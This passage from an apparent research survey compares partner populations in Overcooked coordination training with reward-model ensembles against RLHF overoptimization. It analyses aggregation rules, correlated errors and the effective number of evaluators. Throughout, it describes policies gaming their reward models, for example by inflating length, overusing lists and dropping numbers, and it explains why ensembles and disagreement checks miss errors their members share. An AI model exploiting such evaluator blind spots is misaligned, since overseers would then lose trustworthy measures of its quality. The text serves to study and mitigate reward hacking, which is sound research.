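The next table compares the full method with two versions that kept only the finished partners. It gives the average number of soups delivered per 540-step game across the five kitchens.

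| Test partner | Full method | Finished partners only | Finished partners with four network designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned human | 10.6 | 4.7 | 7.0 |
| Held-out self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.6 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 | 3.2 |

Removing the unskilled partners more than halved the score with the cloned human. Varying the network design made up for some of this loss, but added nothing when the checkpoints were included. The number of seeds mattered less. Agents delivered 8.4 soups with the cloned human after training on 4 seeds, 10.6 after 32 and 10.8 after 128.

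In a test with 114 people, each playing 20 one-minute games, teams with the FCP agent delivered significantly more soups than teams with any other agent. These included a self-play agent and one trained with a cloned human, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. The clone had learned from only half of the five games recorded per kitchen, so the agent trained with it was not the strongest possible baseline. People also preferred the FCP agent to the others, though the preference over the agent trained with the clone was barely significant (p = 0.047).

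The FCP agent used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also trained with partners that stand still, as people do for most of a game of *Overcooked*. Fully trained self-play agents rarely stand still, but untrained and half-trained ones do.

### Training against five reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tests ensembles in a version of Gao and colleagues' synthetic experiment. A gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Human labellers often disagree, so the researchers made a second dataset with 25% of the labels flipped.

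Each ensemble had five proxy reward models, trained on identical data with identical settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The researchers combined the scores r₁, …, r_k in three ways:

- mean: (1/k) Σᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- worst case: minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)
- variance penalty: the mean minus λ times the variance of the k scores

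The choice of rule can change which answer wins. Suppose three reward models score two answers to the same prompt:

| | Scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty, λ = 0.1 | Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6, 1, 2 | 3.00 | 1 | 2.53 | 0.67 |
| Answer B | 3, 2, 2.5 | 2.50 | 2 | 2.48 | 2.42 |

The mean favours A because one reward model gives it a very high score. The worst case favours B. The variance penalty narrowly favours A when λ is 0.1 and clearly favours B when it is 0.5. If the 6 is a mistake, the cautious rules prevent the policy from exploiting it. But those rules also reject A if it is an unusual and excellent answer that only the first reward model scored correctly.

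The mean is the least protective of the three rules because one faulty member can still pull it up. This effect was limited in the ShapeWorld experiment because each of the thirty listeners contributed a probability, which can't exceed 1, whereas a reward model's score has no upper bound.

The cautious rules also have a weakness, because a reward model's scores have no fixed zero. If we subtract 5 from both of the first reward model's scores above, A's scores become 1, 1 and 2, and B's become −2, 2 and 2.5. The mean still favours A by half a point, but the worst case and the variance penalty switch to A. Developers who use either cautious rule therefore have to put the reward models' scores on a common scale first.

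### How well the three rules worked

For best-of-n sampling, the researchers sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With 44-million-parameter reward models, all three rules raised the final gold score, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. (The paper's abstract puts the largest gain at 70%.) The worst-case rule and the variance penalty showed no overoptimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

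These gains are relative to the average result from optimising against each of the five reward models separately. Some of the five led to overoptimization and others didn't, even though only their seeds differed, so at least part of the problem was errors specific to individual reward models. The developer couldn't have used validation loss to pick a safe one, because the model with the highest loss was among those that didn't lead to overoptimization.

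Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final score considerably. The ensembles with the small KL penalty remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

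With noisy labels, the variance among the five reward models' scores for the policy's answers grew about 2.5 times during training on their mean score, but only about 20% during training with a variance penalty. The policy trained on the mean was apparently moving towards answers that some of the reward models overrated, much as an agent can learn the quirks of one teammate.

With noisy labels and best-of-n sampling, the rules performed about equally on another measure, how often the ensemble's answers beat a single reward model's according to the gold scores. Using 44-million-parameter models, the mean won 57.8% of comparisons, the worst case 58.3% and the variance penalty 58.2%. The choice of rule mattered more in reinforcement learning with the smallest reward models, where the mean won 50.8%, no better than a single reward model, and the variance penalty won 59.0%.

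In sample answers, the ensembles reduced repetition but didn't prevent factual errors. When asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the policy trained by reinforcement learning on a single reward model named the right one, then repeated that it was a major hub until it ran out of space. The two policies trained with the cautious rules repeated themselves less, but one put the airport 43 miles away and the other put it 70 miles east of the city. The airport is about 14 miles south of the centre, so the repetitive answer's figure of 10 miles was the closest of the three.

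### Matching the rules to kinds of partner

The mean rule corresponds closely to training with a random partner. In population training, the agent maximises its average return over K frozen partners:

(1/K) Σ_k J(π, μ_k)

Replacing J(π, μ_k) with the policy's average score from reward model k gives the objective for training on the ensemble's mean score. Developers could also score each answer with one reward model drawn at random, which would give the same training signal on average, but with more noise.

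The worst-case rule looks like preparing for the worst partner in the pool, but it is more pessimistic. An agent preparing for its worst partner maximises min_k J(π, μ_k), in which one partner is the worst over all games. The ensemble rule takes a separate minimum for each answer, and

E[minᵢ rᵢ(x, y)] ≤ minᵢ E[rᵢ(x, y)]

Suppose a policy answers two prompts. The first reward model scores the answers 4 and 0, and the second scores them 0 and 4. The policy averages 2 with each model, so its score with its worst evaluator is 2. Taking the minimum for each answer instead gives 0 both times. The equivalent in *Overcooked* would be an opponent who foresees how each game will turn out and picks the partner who will do worst in it.

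In *PopGen*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) compromise between training for the average partner and training for the worst one. They draw partners more often if the agent has been doing badly with them, so that the agent can't raise its average by improving only with the easy ones.

A variance penalty makes little sense for teammates. Suppose an agent delivers 10 soups with an expert and 4 with a beginner, for a mean of 7 and a variance of 9. If its training score is the mean minus λ times the variance, with λ = 0.5, it scores 2.5. If it then learns to deliver 14 soups with the expert and still delivers 4 with the beginner, the mean rises to 9 but the variance rises to 25, so its score drops to −3.5. The same arithmetic applies to reward models, but the penalty makes more sense there because one unusually high score may well be an error.

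In the experiments with teammates, every score is the number of soups actually delivered. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* lists the need for a known, fixed reward function as a limitation of FCP, and RLHF uses an ensemble because it has no such function.

### An average of reward models is one reward model

The mean of five frozen reward models is a fixed function from text to numbers, and so is their minimum or their mean minus a variance penalty. However many members the ensemble has, the policy still trains against one frozen scorer. That scorer should be better than a randomly chosen member, but the policy can overoptimize it in the same way.

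Teammates don't combine like this. If one cook always goes clockwise round the Coordination Ring and another always goes anticlockwise, averaging their action probabilities produces a cook who picks a direction at random at every step and makes little progress. An agent trained with this cook would learn to deal with dithering, which neither of the original cooks does.

A population of training partners can also formally be treated as a single partner who draws an identity before the game and keeps it. But an agent can work out that identity from the partner's moves, whereas a policy gets no clue about which reward model was randomly chosen before it finishes its answer.

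Teiletche and colleagues found that their agent had learned to use this kind of information. In *Overcooked*, it picked up dishes and served when its partner fetched onions, and fetched onions and cooked when its partner took the dish. They tested it with four scripted partners it had never played with, and no fixed division of labour would have suited all four. Across these partners, its completed subtasks were split almost evenly: 26% were loading onions, 26% starting a pot, 27% scooping soup and 21% serving.

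A policy trained against an ensemble of reward models doesn't need to learn to adapt to each one. The differences between the models are mostly mistakes, so the ideal answer would satisfy all of them at once. Training partners, however, can differ without being wrong. Two cooks may go around the kitchen in different directions, and a good teammate should adapt to each.

The same reasoning explains why FCP's most valuable ingredient doesn't carry over. An untrained cook is useful in a training pool because people also stand around, and the soups an agent delivers despite such a partner are real. An untrained reward model gives arbitrary scores, so including one would add noise to the mean. It would be worse under the worst-case rule, where its score would decide the result whenever it was the lowest.

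Without its checkpoints, an FCP population consists of finished agents that differ only in their seeds, just as the members of the ensembles above do. That version of FCP did badly with new partners, while the ensembles helped a great deal. Varying only the seed can average out some scoring errors while falling far short of covering the different ways people play the cooking game.

### Does more diversity help?

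Coordination researchers usually advise making training partners as different from one another as possible. Two 2026 studies tested this advice in *Overcooked* and reached opposite conclusions.

Teiletche and colleagues used a language model to build their population. The model wrote many short descriptions of ways to play, such as specialising in carrying onions to the pot, and selected those that were realistic, relevant and specific. It then wrote a program for each one and revised the program until its play matched the description. The researchers froze these programs and trained an agent with them.

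To measure the effect of diversity, the experiment used training pools with 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 8 distinct behaviours, and five pools for each number. Every pool contained eight partners, with duplicates where necessary, so the amount of training stayed the same. Every agent trained with one or two behaviours failed almost completely with at least one held-out partner, but the worst result improved sharply with three or more. Adding the fourth behaviour raised the average reward by 34%, and gains levelled off beyond that.

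The method had the highest average reward in all four games tested, although in *Overcooked* and one other game its lead over the best rival was within the variation between runs. Its score with its worst partner in *Overcooked* averaged 31.2 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 44.6, so a single training run might have produced an agent that scored far below the average. All the test partners were scripted programs, and the researchers say they still need a study with people.

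Their version of FCP scored zero with its worst partner. Nearly all the partners it produced fetched onions, regardless of seed, so the agent trained with them never learned to load an onion itself. An agent trained with many partners can still fail to learn a skill if nearly all of them do that part of the task for it.

Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues report the opposite result in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). They used quality-diversity search, which divides possible behaviours into a grid and looks for the best team in each cell. Their grid had 1,000 cells, based on how many onions and dishes a cook picked up and how many ingredients went into the pot. To compare the resulting population with four made by established methods, they trained an agent on each and tested it with new artificial partners in six kitchens.

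| How the researchers made the partners | Spread of skill | Spread of subtasks | Points lost when the partner changes mid-game | Normalised score with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCP | 16.36 | 7.46 | 11.84 | 0.38 |
| Bonus for varied actions | 16.97 | 6.65 | 9.82 | 0.47 |
| Bonus for varied courses of play | 16.24 | 7.24 | 6.59 | 0.46 |
| Random rewards for different subtasks | 14.32 | 8.61 | 32.81 | 0.51 |
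| Quality-diversity search | 4.77 | 10.34 | −8.55 | 0.24 |

The population with the widest spread of subtasks led to the worst coordination. Across the five populations, the rank correlation between this spread and the final score was −0.4.

The fourth column comes from a test of whether the agent was keeping track of its partner. Halfway through a game, the researchers replaced the partner with another from the training pool. An agent that had worked out how its first partner played should do worse after the change, because its expectations would be wrong. The agent from the quality-diversity population did slightly better, which suggests that it played the same way with everyone. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the final score. Hedayatian and colleagues conclude that a population should help the agent learn to model its partners, not simply be diverse.

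That is a plausible reading, but five populations are very few. A random ordering of five items would give a correlation of 0.7 or more in 14 of 120 cases. The comparison also has two confounders. All the agents in the quality-diversity population were made from one trained agent by changing only the last layer of its network, and their spread of skill was less than a third of any other population's. They may have failed as training partners because the pool contained too few beginners, as one would expect from the FCP experiments. The researchers also used test partners trained in much the same way as the population that came first, by rewarding random mixtures of subtasks.

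Diversity may help only when it covers the partners an agent will actually meet, which would make the two studies easier to reconcile. Teiletche and colleagues filtered their behaviours for realism, whereas the grid search rewarded any combination of counts that could still earn points. The learner also matters. Zhang and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens performed poorly with standard networks, while their own agent succeeded with the help of its prediction task.

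Diversity is an even poorer guide for reward-model ensembles than for populations of training partners. The easiest way to make an ensemble more diverse is to add a reward model that scores at random. Diversity helps an ensemble only if each reward model is also reasonably accurate.

Ensemble size also had diminishing returns. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, results improved noticeably between three members and four but were usually very similar for four and five. The reasons are probably different from those in *PopGen*, where four well-chosen behaviours covered most of the jobs in a small kitchen. By contrast, FCP, which relies on random seeds to produce variety, kept improving until its population reached about 32.

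Averaging the k members of an ensemble shrinks the typical error by a factor of √k if their errors are independent and equal in size. Four members halve the error, and a fifth reduces it only to 45% of the original. This explains why additional members soon stop being worth adding, but not why there would be a clear step between three members and four, which may depend on which reward model happened to be fourth.

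### Averaging weights instead of scores

An ensemble of five reward models has to score every answer five times. WARM (weight-averaged reward models) avoids this by averaging the networks' parameters into one reward model, which takes no more compute to run than any single member.

If a reward model's score is a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y), averaging the weights of several models gives the same result as averaging their scores. This doesn't hold for deeper networks. For example, a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b will multiply it by 4 whether a = b = 2 or a = b = −2. Averaging the weights of those two networks makes both weights 0, so the output is always 0. Weight averaging works best when the networks start from the same pretrained model and stay fairly close to it, which also makes them more likely to share errors.

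WARM shows how an ensemble differs from a population. Developers can merge several reward models into one network and still hope to keep much of the benefit, because they only wanted a better score. Merging 96 cooks into one would leave the agent with a single partner again and no reason to learn to tell partners apart.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, compare their related method with WARM and ordinary ensembles. They copy some of a language model's layers eight times to make eight "experts". One expert is always active, and the network learns which of the other seven to use for each piece of text. After training the model on preference data, they merge the experts into an ordinary reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters.

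They tested the methods by using reward models built on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model, to train policies with reinforcement learning. The ensembles had four members with different seeds, whose scores were combined by the mean, the worst case or the variance penalty. WARM averaged three reward models trained with different learning rates. Fu and Xue's merged model, trained with four or six of the seven optional experts active, generally led to higher gold scores than any of these.

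It didn't eliminate overoptimization. The gold scores still peaked and then declined, though they ended far above those from a single ordinary reward model. Merging also had a drawback in one comparison. With six optional experts active, the merged model's gold score reached a higher peak and then fell, while the unmerged version's generally kept rising.

All the reward models in this comparison were weak. On a test of helpfulness, the single reward model agreed with people's choices 44.6% of the time, which is worse than chance. The ensembles agreed about 55% of the time, and the best merged model 57.6%. Ensembling or merging may help less when the reward models are more accurate, although the 2023 experiments found that ensembles still helped when each member had 1.3 billion parameters.

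The gold reward model is a bigger concern. In the 2023 experiments, it produced the labels, so its scores were the true reward, and the only errors in the labels were random flips. Fu and Xue trained their gold model, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, on the same human preferences as the proxies. A policy that exploited a bias in those labels could therefore raise the gold score along with the proxy scores.

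## Why do reward models in an ensemble share errors, and how much diversity is left?

Combining reward models removes only the errors that differ between them. If five reward models all overrate long summaries, their average overrates long summaries too, and so does their minimum. An ensemble's benefit therefore depends on how much its members' errors overlap, and members that start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels have a lot in common.

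### Cross-play between reward models

A reward model is pretrained on a very large amount of ordinary text, then fine-tuned on preference comparisons. In most ensembles, the members share the same pretraining and differ only in fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, varied both. They pretrained five networks from scratch, each with its own random seed, which set the starting weights and determined which part of a web corpus the network saw. They then fine-tuned each network five times, producing 25 reward models.

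They did this for three sizes of T5, a language model from Google (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), and for three tasks:

- summarising Reddit posts, using people's choices between summaries
- replying helpfully in a conversation, using the preference data that Bai and colleagues collected
- summarising news articles accurately, using a reward model trained to judge whether one text follows from another

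On ordinary validation data, the 25 reward models were nearly interchangeable. The largest ones matched people's choice of Reddit summary 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

Selection brought out the differences. The researchers had one reward model pick the best of n summaries, then scored the winner with that same model, with others built on the same pretrained network, and with others built on different pretrained networks. This is a cross-play test. These are the average scores for the largest models:

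| Summaries to choose from | The model that chose | Others with the same pretraining | Others with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 |

Selecting the summary that a reward model scored highest out of 64 raised that model's score by 2.21 points. Scores from other reward models rose 89% as much if they shared its pretraining and 76% as much if they didn't. Larger networks didn't raise these shares, which were 94% and 80% for the smallest size. Two of the largest reward models gave the same summary the top score in 43% of cases if they shared their pretraining and in 26% if they didn't.

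Best-of-64 sampling is weak optimisation, with a KL divergence of only about 3.2, which may be why these losses look mild next to the collapse of the SAD agents' cross-play scores in Hanabi. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries diverged further, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. The 76% also includes any score increases that come from errors shared by all 25 models, so it doesn't measure real improvement.

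In the split-data experiment by Bai and colleagues, the two reward models had base networks pretrained on the same text. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that this similarity may have hidden part of the overoptimization.

### Fine-tune ensembles and pretrain ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tune ensemble share a pretrained network, while each member of a pretrain ensemble has its own. They added a small penalty during fine-tuning that pulled the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero, to put the members' scores on a common scale.

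A larger T5 reward model, trained on the same preferences, compared each selected answer with an ordinary answer from the same policy. With the largest reward models and the mean rule, the selected answers won this often:

| Selector | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Conversations, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 90.0% | 81.6% |

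On summaries, an ensemble with five pretraining seeds gained 4.7 points over a single reward model, more than twice as much as an ensemble with five fine-tuning seeds. In conversations, the fine-tuning ensemble, which takes less compute to train, provided most of the benefit. When the task was to write accurate news summaries, neither ensemble helped much.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test. Lowering the penalty coefficient λ from 0.03 to 0.01 lets the policy move further from its starting point. The next table gives the evaluator's score for Reddit summaries at λ = 0.03 and then at λ = 0.01, again with the mean rule:

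| Size of each reward model | Single reward model | Fine-tune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −0.46 / −1.78 | −0.46 / −1.31 | −0.34 / −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.51 / 1.43 | 1.66 / 1.56 | 1.85 / 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.59 / 1.73 | 2.09 / 2.36 | 2.00 / 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, the extra optimisation made the summaries worse with every method. At the middle size, it improved them only with the pretrain ensemble. At the largest size, it improved them with every method, and the two ensembles performed almost equally well, so pretraining five networks helped very little.

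All these scores come from an evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models it was used to check. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those preferences, to compare answers. Ensembles still beat single reward models in these comparisons, but overoptimization was more common. Win rates fell as the policy moved further from its starting point, and the first evaluator had missed some of this decline.

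### Exploits that survived the ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for changes in the trained policies' writing and found five that the pretrain ensemble did not prevent.

In conversations, lists made up about 8% of the answers in the preference data but roughly 50% of the policy's answers after reinforcement learning. For Reddit posts, the policy trained on the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before, and the longest passage copied directly from the post also doubled in length. News summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, which makes them less likely to contradict the article.

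Not every member of the ensemble led to the list habit. Of five policies, each trained on a different member, three used lists in about half of their responses, and so did the policy trained on the average of all five. If three reward models overrate lists by 2 points and the other two score them correctly, the mean still overrates them by 1.2, which may be enough for a policy to exploit. The worst-case rule would stop that error, but not one that all five made.

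### Where the shared errors come from

Some of the shared errors come from the labels. People slightly preferred summaries that were longer or that copied more from the post. Every member of the ensemble learned from those choices, whatever its seed, and reinforcement learning turned a slight preference into a doubling.

Lists were about equally common among the answers people preferred and the answers they rejected, so the labels don't obviously explain why the reward models favoured lists. Perhaps lists tended to appear alongside something else that people liked, or the pretrained networks may already have associated lists with helpful writing. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The five networks had different seeds, but they had the same design and learned from samples of the same web corpus, so they probably picked up similar associations.

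Reward models also share errors because they extrapolate in similar ways. Suppose people compared summaries of 20 to 50 words, and three reward models learned that each additional word is worth 0.09, 0.10 or 0.11 points. Within that range, the models are hard to tell apart and may all be right. If the policy then writes a bloated 200-word summary, the models score it 16.2, 18.0 and 19.8 points above a 20-word summary. They disagree more than before, but even the lowest score is far above that of any summary in the data.

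Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that something like this happened. Ensembles are usually good at detecting close calls near their training data but tend to be overconfident far from it, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

### How many independent reward models is an ensemble worth?

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. Let eⱼ be the error of reward model j, meaning its score minus the true reward. Suppose each of the J errors averages zero over some set of answers and has variance σ², and the average correlation between two of them is ρ. The variance of the mean error ē is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ², so

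Var(ē) = (1/J²) · [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ² · [1 + (J − 1)ρ] / J

J independent errors would give σ²/J. The ensemble is therefore as good as a smaller number of independent reward models, which we can call its effective number:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula for samples in which people from the same household or village give similar answers. As J grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and can't exceed it.

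| Correlation ρ | Five reward models | Twenty reward models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 20.00 | none |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.92 | 2.33 | 2.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

If the reward models' errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.6, five models are equivalent to 1.47 independent ones, and adding more can't raise this effective number above 1.67. The typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the effective number, so it is 18% lower with five models than with one, and at most 23% lower however many are added.

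The same ρ determines how much of an inflated score a held-out reward model would expose. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the true reward. If a policy selects answers for their score on one reward model, a second model will overstate those answers too, by ρ times as much. At ρ = 0.6, cross-play reveals 40% of the overstatement and misses the rest. (The 76% that Eisenstein and colleagues found isn't an estimate of ρ, because part of the gain was presumably deserved.)

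### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, a preprint from August, that the members' scores can't show whether the members share an error. Each score is the answer's true reward plus the reward model's error, so if the true reward were higher by h and every model's error were lower by h, the scores would be the same. For example, if five reward models all give an answer 5 points, the answer may be worth 5 and all five may be right, or it may be worth 2 and all five may be 3 too high. No calculation that uses only the scores can distinguish the two cases.

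Disagreement measures the other part of the error. Define it as the variance of the J scores around their own mean. If the reward models have no separate offsets for the prompt, its expected value is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (J − 1)/J

Adding this to the variance of the mean error always gives σ², so for a fixed σ² more of one implies less of the other. With five reward models and σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Variance of the mean's error |
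|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

The ensemble whose members disagree most has the most reliable average, so the low disagreement in the bottom row could wrongly reassure a developer. Penalising the variance of the scores also misses errors that the members share, since it lowers an answer's reward only when the members disagree about it.

Low disagreement is still reassuring about a single answer if the developer has other reasons to think ρ is small, but those reasons have to come from outside the ensemble.

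Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, had already found that disagreement within an ensemble was a poor guide to which comparisons to label. They wanted to reduce labelling by asking people only about pairs of summaries on which the ensemble disagreed. Their reward models all started from one pretrained network with 417 million parameters, and they used several methods to choose 4,096 comparisons for labelling. Neither of the two methods that used the ensemble did better than choosing at random.

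To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labellers with a model trained on all the human labels, so that they knew the correct probability for every comparison. Disagreement among the ensemble's members had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the ensemble's actual error. Larger ensembles and larger networks did modestly better. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained network. Earlier work on simulated robots and Atari games had found that a similar method helped in about three quarters of tasks, but researchers doing that kind of work on uncertainty mostly train their networks from scratch. The gains that Eisenstein and colleagues got from separate pretraining support the suspicion, although they didn't repeat the test with model-generated labels.

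### How much a search can exploit

An error matters more when something searches for it. Afrin and Shihab work out how much more for best-of-n sampling, with K as the number of answers. If the mean error has variance v and its extremes are no more common than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the winning answer is at most

√(2v log K)

plus any constant offset that the reward models share for that prompt. The expected loss in true reward, compared with the best answer among the K, is at most twice this amount, and the offset drops out because it can't affect which answer wins.

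With σ² = 1 and K = 64, the bound for a single reward model (v = 1) is 2.88 points. For five with ρ = 0.6, v = 0.68 and the bound is 2.38. Adding more reward models with the same correlation can't lower it below 2.23, whereas five independent ones would lower it to 1.29. The five correlated reward models have the same bound with 64 answers as one reward model has with 17, so a developer who switches from one to five but also goes from 17 answers to 64 gets no reduction in the bound.

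The bound sets an upper limit rather than predicting the actual value, and it assumes that the errors behave the same way throughout the search. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches that adapt to earlier scores, but only if the errors still meet the condition after each adaptation. They say the condition can fail when a policy trains against the ensemble, which is the case that matters most for RLHF. They also failed to turn the theory into a guarantee for real mathematics problems. They had 80 pairs of answers for estimating the variance and would have needed roughly 100,000 to get a useful figure.

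Measuring ρ for real reward models is also awkward because it requires the true reward. If a stronger judge stands in for it, that judge's mistakes enter every reward model's estimated error and look exactly like a shared error. Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for four learned judges, but they measured errors against another learned judge, so the true number could be higher. Their solution is to use two stand-ins whose mistakes are unrelated. Multiplying the errors measured against one by those measured against the other makes the stand-ins' mistakes cancel on average.

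### Do models from different companies make different mistakes?

If ensemble members with one ancestor are too similar, one could take them from different companies instead. Most of the evidence on this comes from language models that answer questions or act as judges, not trained reward models, but many reward models start out as such language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On a public leaderboard of 71 models, pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard of 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

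Sharing a developer or an architecture made surprisingly little difference to how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both missed. On the larger leaderboard, otherwise average pairs matched about 40% of the time. Having the same developer raised that rate by 6.6 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by 7.6. More accurate models also matched more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, though the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

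The comparison with random guessing probably exaggerates the problem somewhat. Question writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose, so even two people who had never met would often choose the same one.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with a measure that adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities a model assigns to each answer. They compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary look at Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, suggested that changing the architecture may not be enough to restore diversity.

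They also had nine language models judge whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct, without showing the judges the right answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the small Qwen scored 41% and the Llama 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A policy that makes the same mistakes as its evaluator may therefore score too highly even before optimisation begins.

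The effective number comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and 100 people had labelled each item. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent votes. They counted as 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of paired answers in which one is known to be better. Picking the better answer is much closer to what a reward model does.

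The company also made little difference here. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the three most correlated pairs all combined judges from different companies. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each family reduced the effective number to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same difficult items. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would almost never all be wrong together.

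By the same formula, panels of people counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. This comparison slightly favors people, because the correct answer was defined as the majority's choice, so a mistake most people made couldn't count as an error. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, but the trend Goel and colleagues found gives little reason to expect newer models to differ more.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found even higher correlations, with pairwise values of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Three models with ρ = 0.78 would count as 1.17 independent models. Forecasts are a poor guide to reward models, though, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they all reasoned independently.

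### New seeds, new data, new families or exact checks?

Changing the fine-tuning seed is the least expensive way to diversify an ensemble, but it adds the least diversity. New pretraining seeds add more, but few developers would pay to pretrain a large model several times. Models from other families are already available, so using them costs much less than pretraining five networks, and the correlations among Kohli's judges suggest that they help a little. No study here compares same-family and cross-family reward models while holding their accuracy and labels fixed. Afrin and Shihab planned to compare them, but both of their two-member panels came from the same family.

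The effect of new data is harder to assess because the data can differ in several ways. Gleave and Irving gave each ensemble member a different random half of the comparisons, and this made no significant difference. That is unsurprising, since the halves reflect the same labellers' tastes. Even labels from quite different sources produced the same length bias in experiments by Singhal and colleagues. Training some members to judge a different quality should help. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models trained on people's preferences made summaries longer, while those trained on factual consistency made them shorter. Averaging can cancel errors that go in opposite directions, but these were separate tasks with different articles, so nobody knows how the two rewards would have behaved together.

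Developers do combine rewards for different qualities. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied such composite rewards and found that each component stops being useful beyond a certain score. Correlation between the components significantly changed where those points lay. This makes sense, because training that raises one score will also raise another that is correlated with it, so a limit chosen for one component alone may be wrong once they are combined. (The correlation here is between the scores, which can be correlated because both are right.)

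Their remedy is to stop the policy from pushing any component's score past its useful limit. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weight on each component using Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for optimising under constraints. Unlike a variance penalty, a limit on the score doesn't depend on disagreement, so it can work even if every component shares the error. But someone has to find the limits, and they can't be determined from the component scores alone, which keep rising after the answers have started to get worse.

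An exact check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution, is the best candidate for an evaluator with unrelated errors. Even an imperfect evaluator would be valuable if its errors were independent of the others'. Five reward models with ρ = 0.6 count as 1.47 independent ones, and a sixth of the same kind raises the total to only 1.50. A sixth evaluator that is just as noisy but has independent errors raises it to 2.47 if the developer weights it properly, which is more than any number of the original kind could reach. An independent evaluator with twice the error variance would still raise it to 1.97.

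Afrin and Shihab's mathematics experiment shows that even a good ensemble can find far fewer correct answers than an exact check. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and five learned judges scored them. At least one answer was correct on about 37% of the test problems, but the answer with the highest average score was correct on only 10%. More sophisticated ways of combining the scores made no reliable difference. A program that compared each answer with the solution would have found a correct one on all 37%. The language model solved only about 3% of items, so correct answers were rare, and the gap would probably be smaller with a better model.

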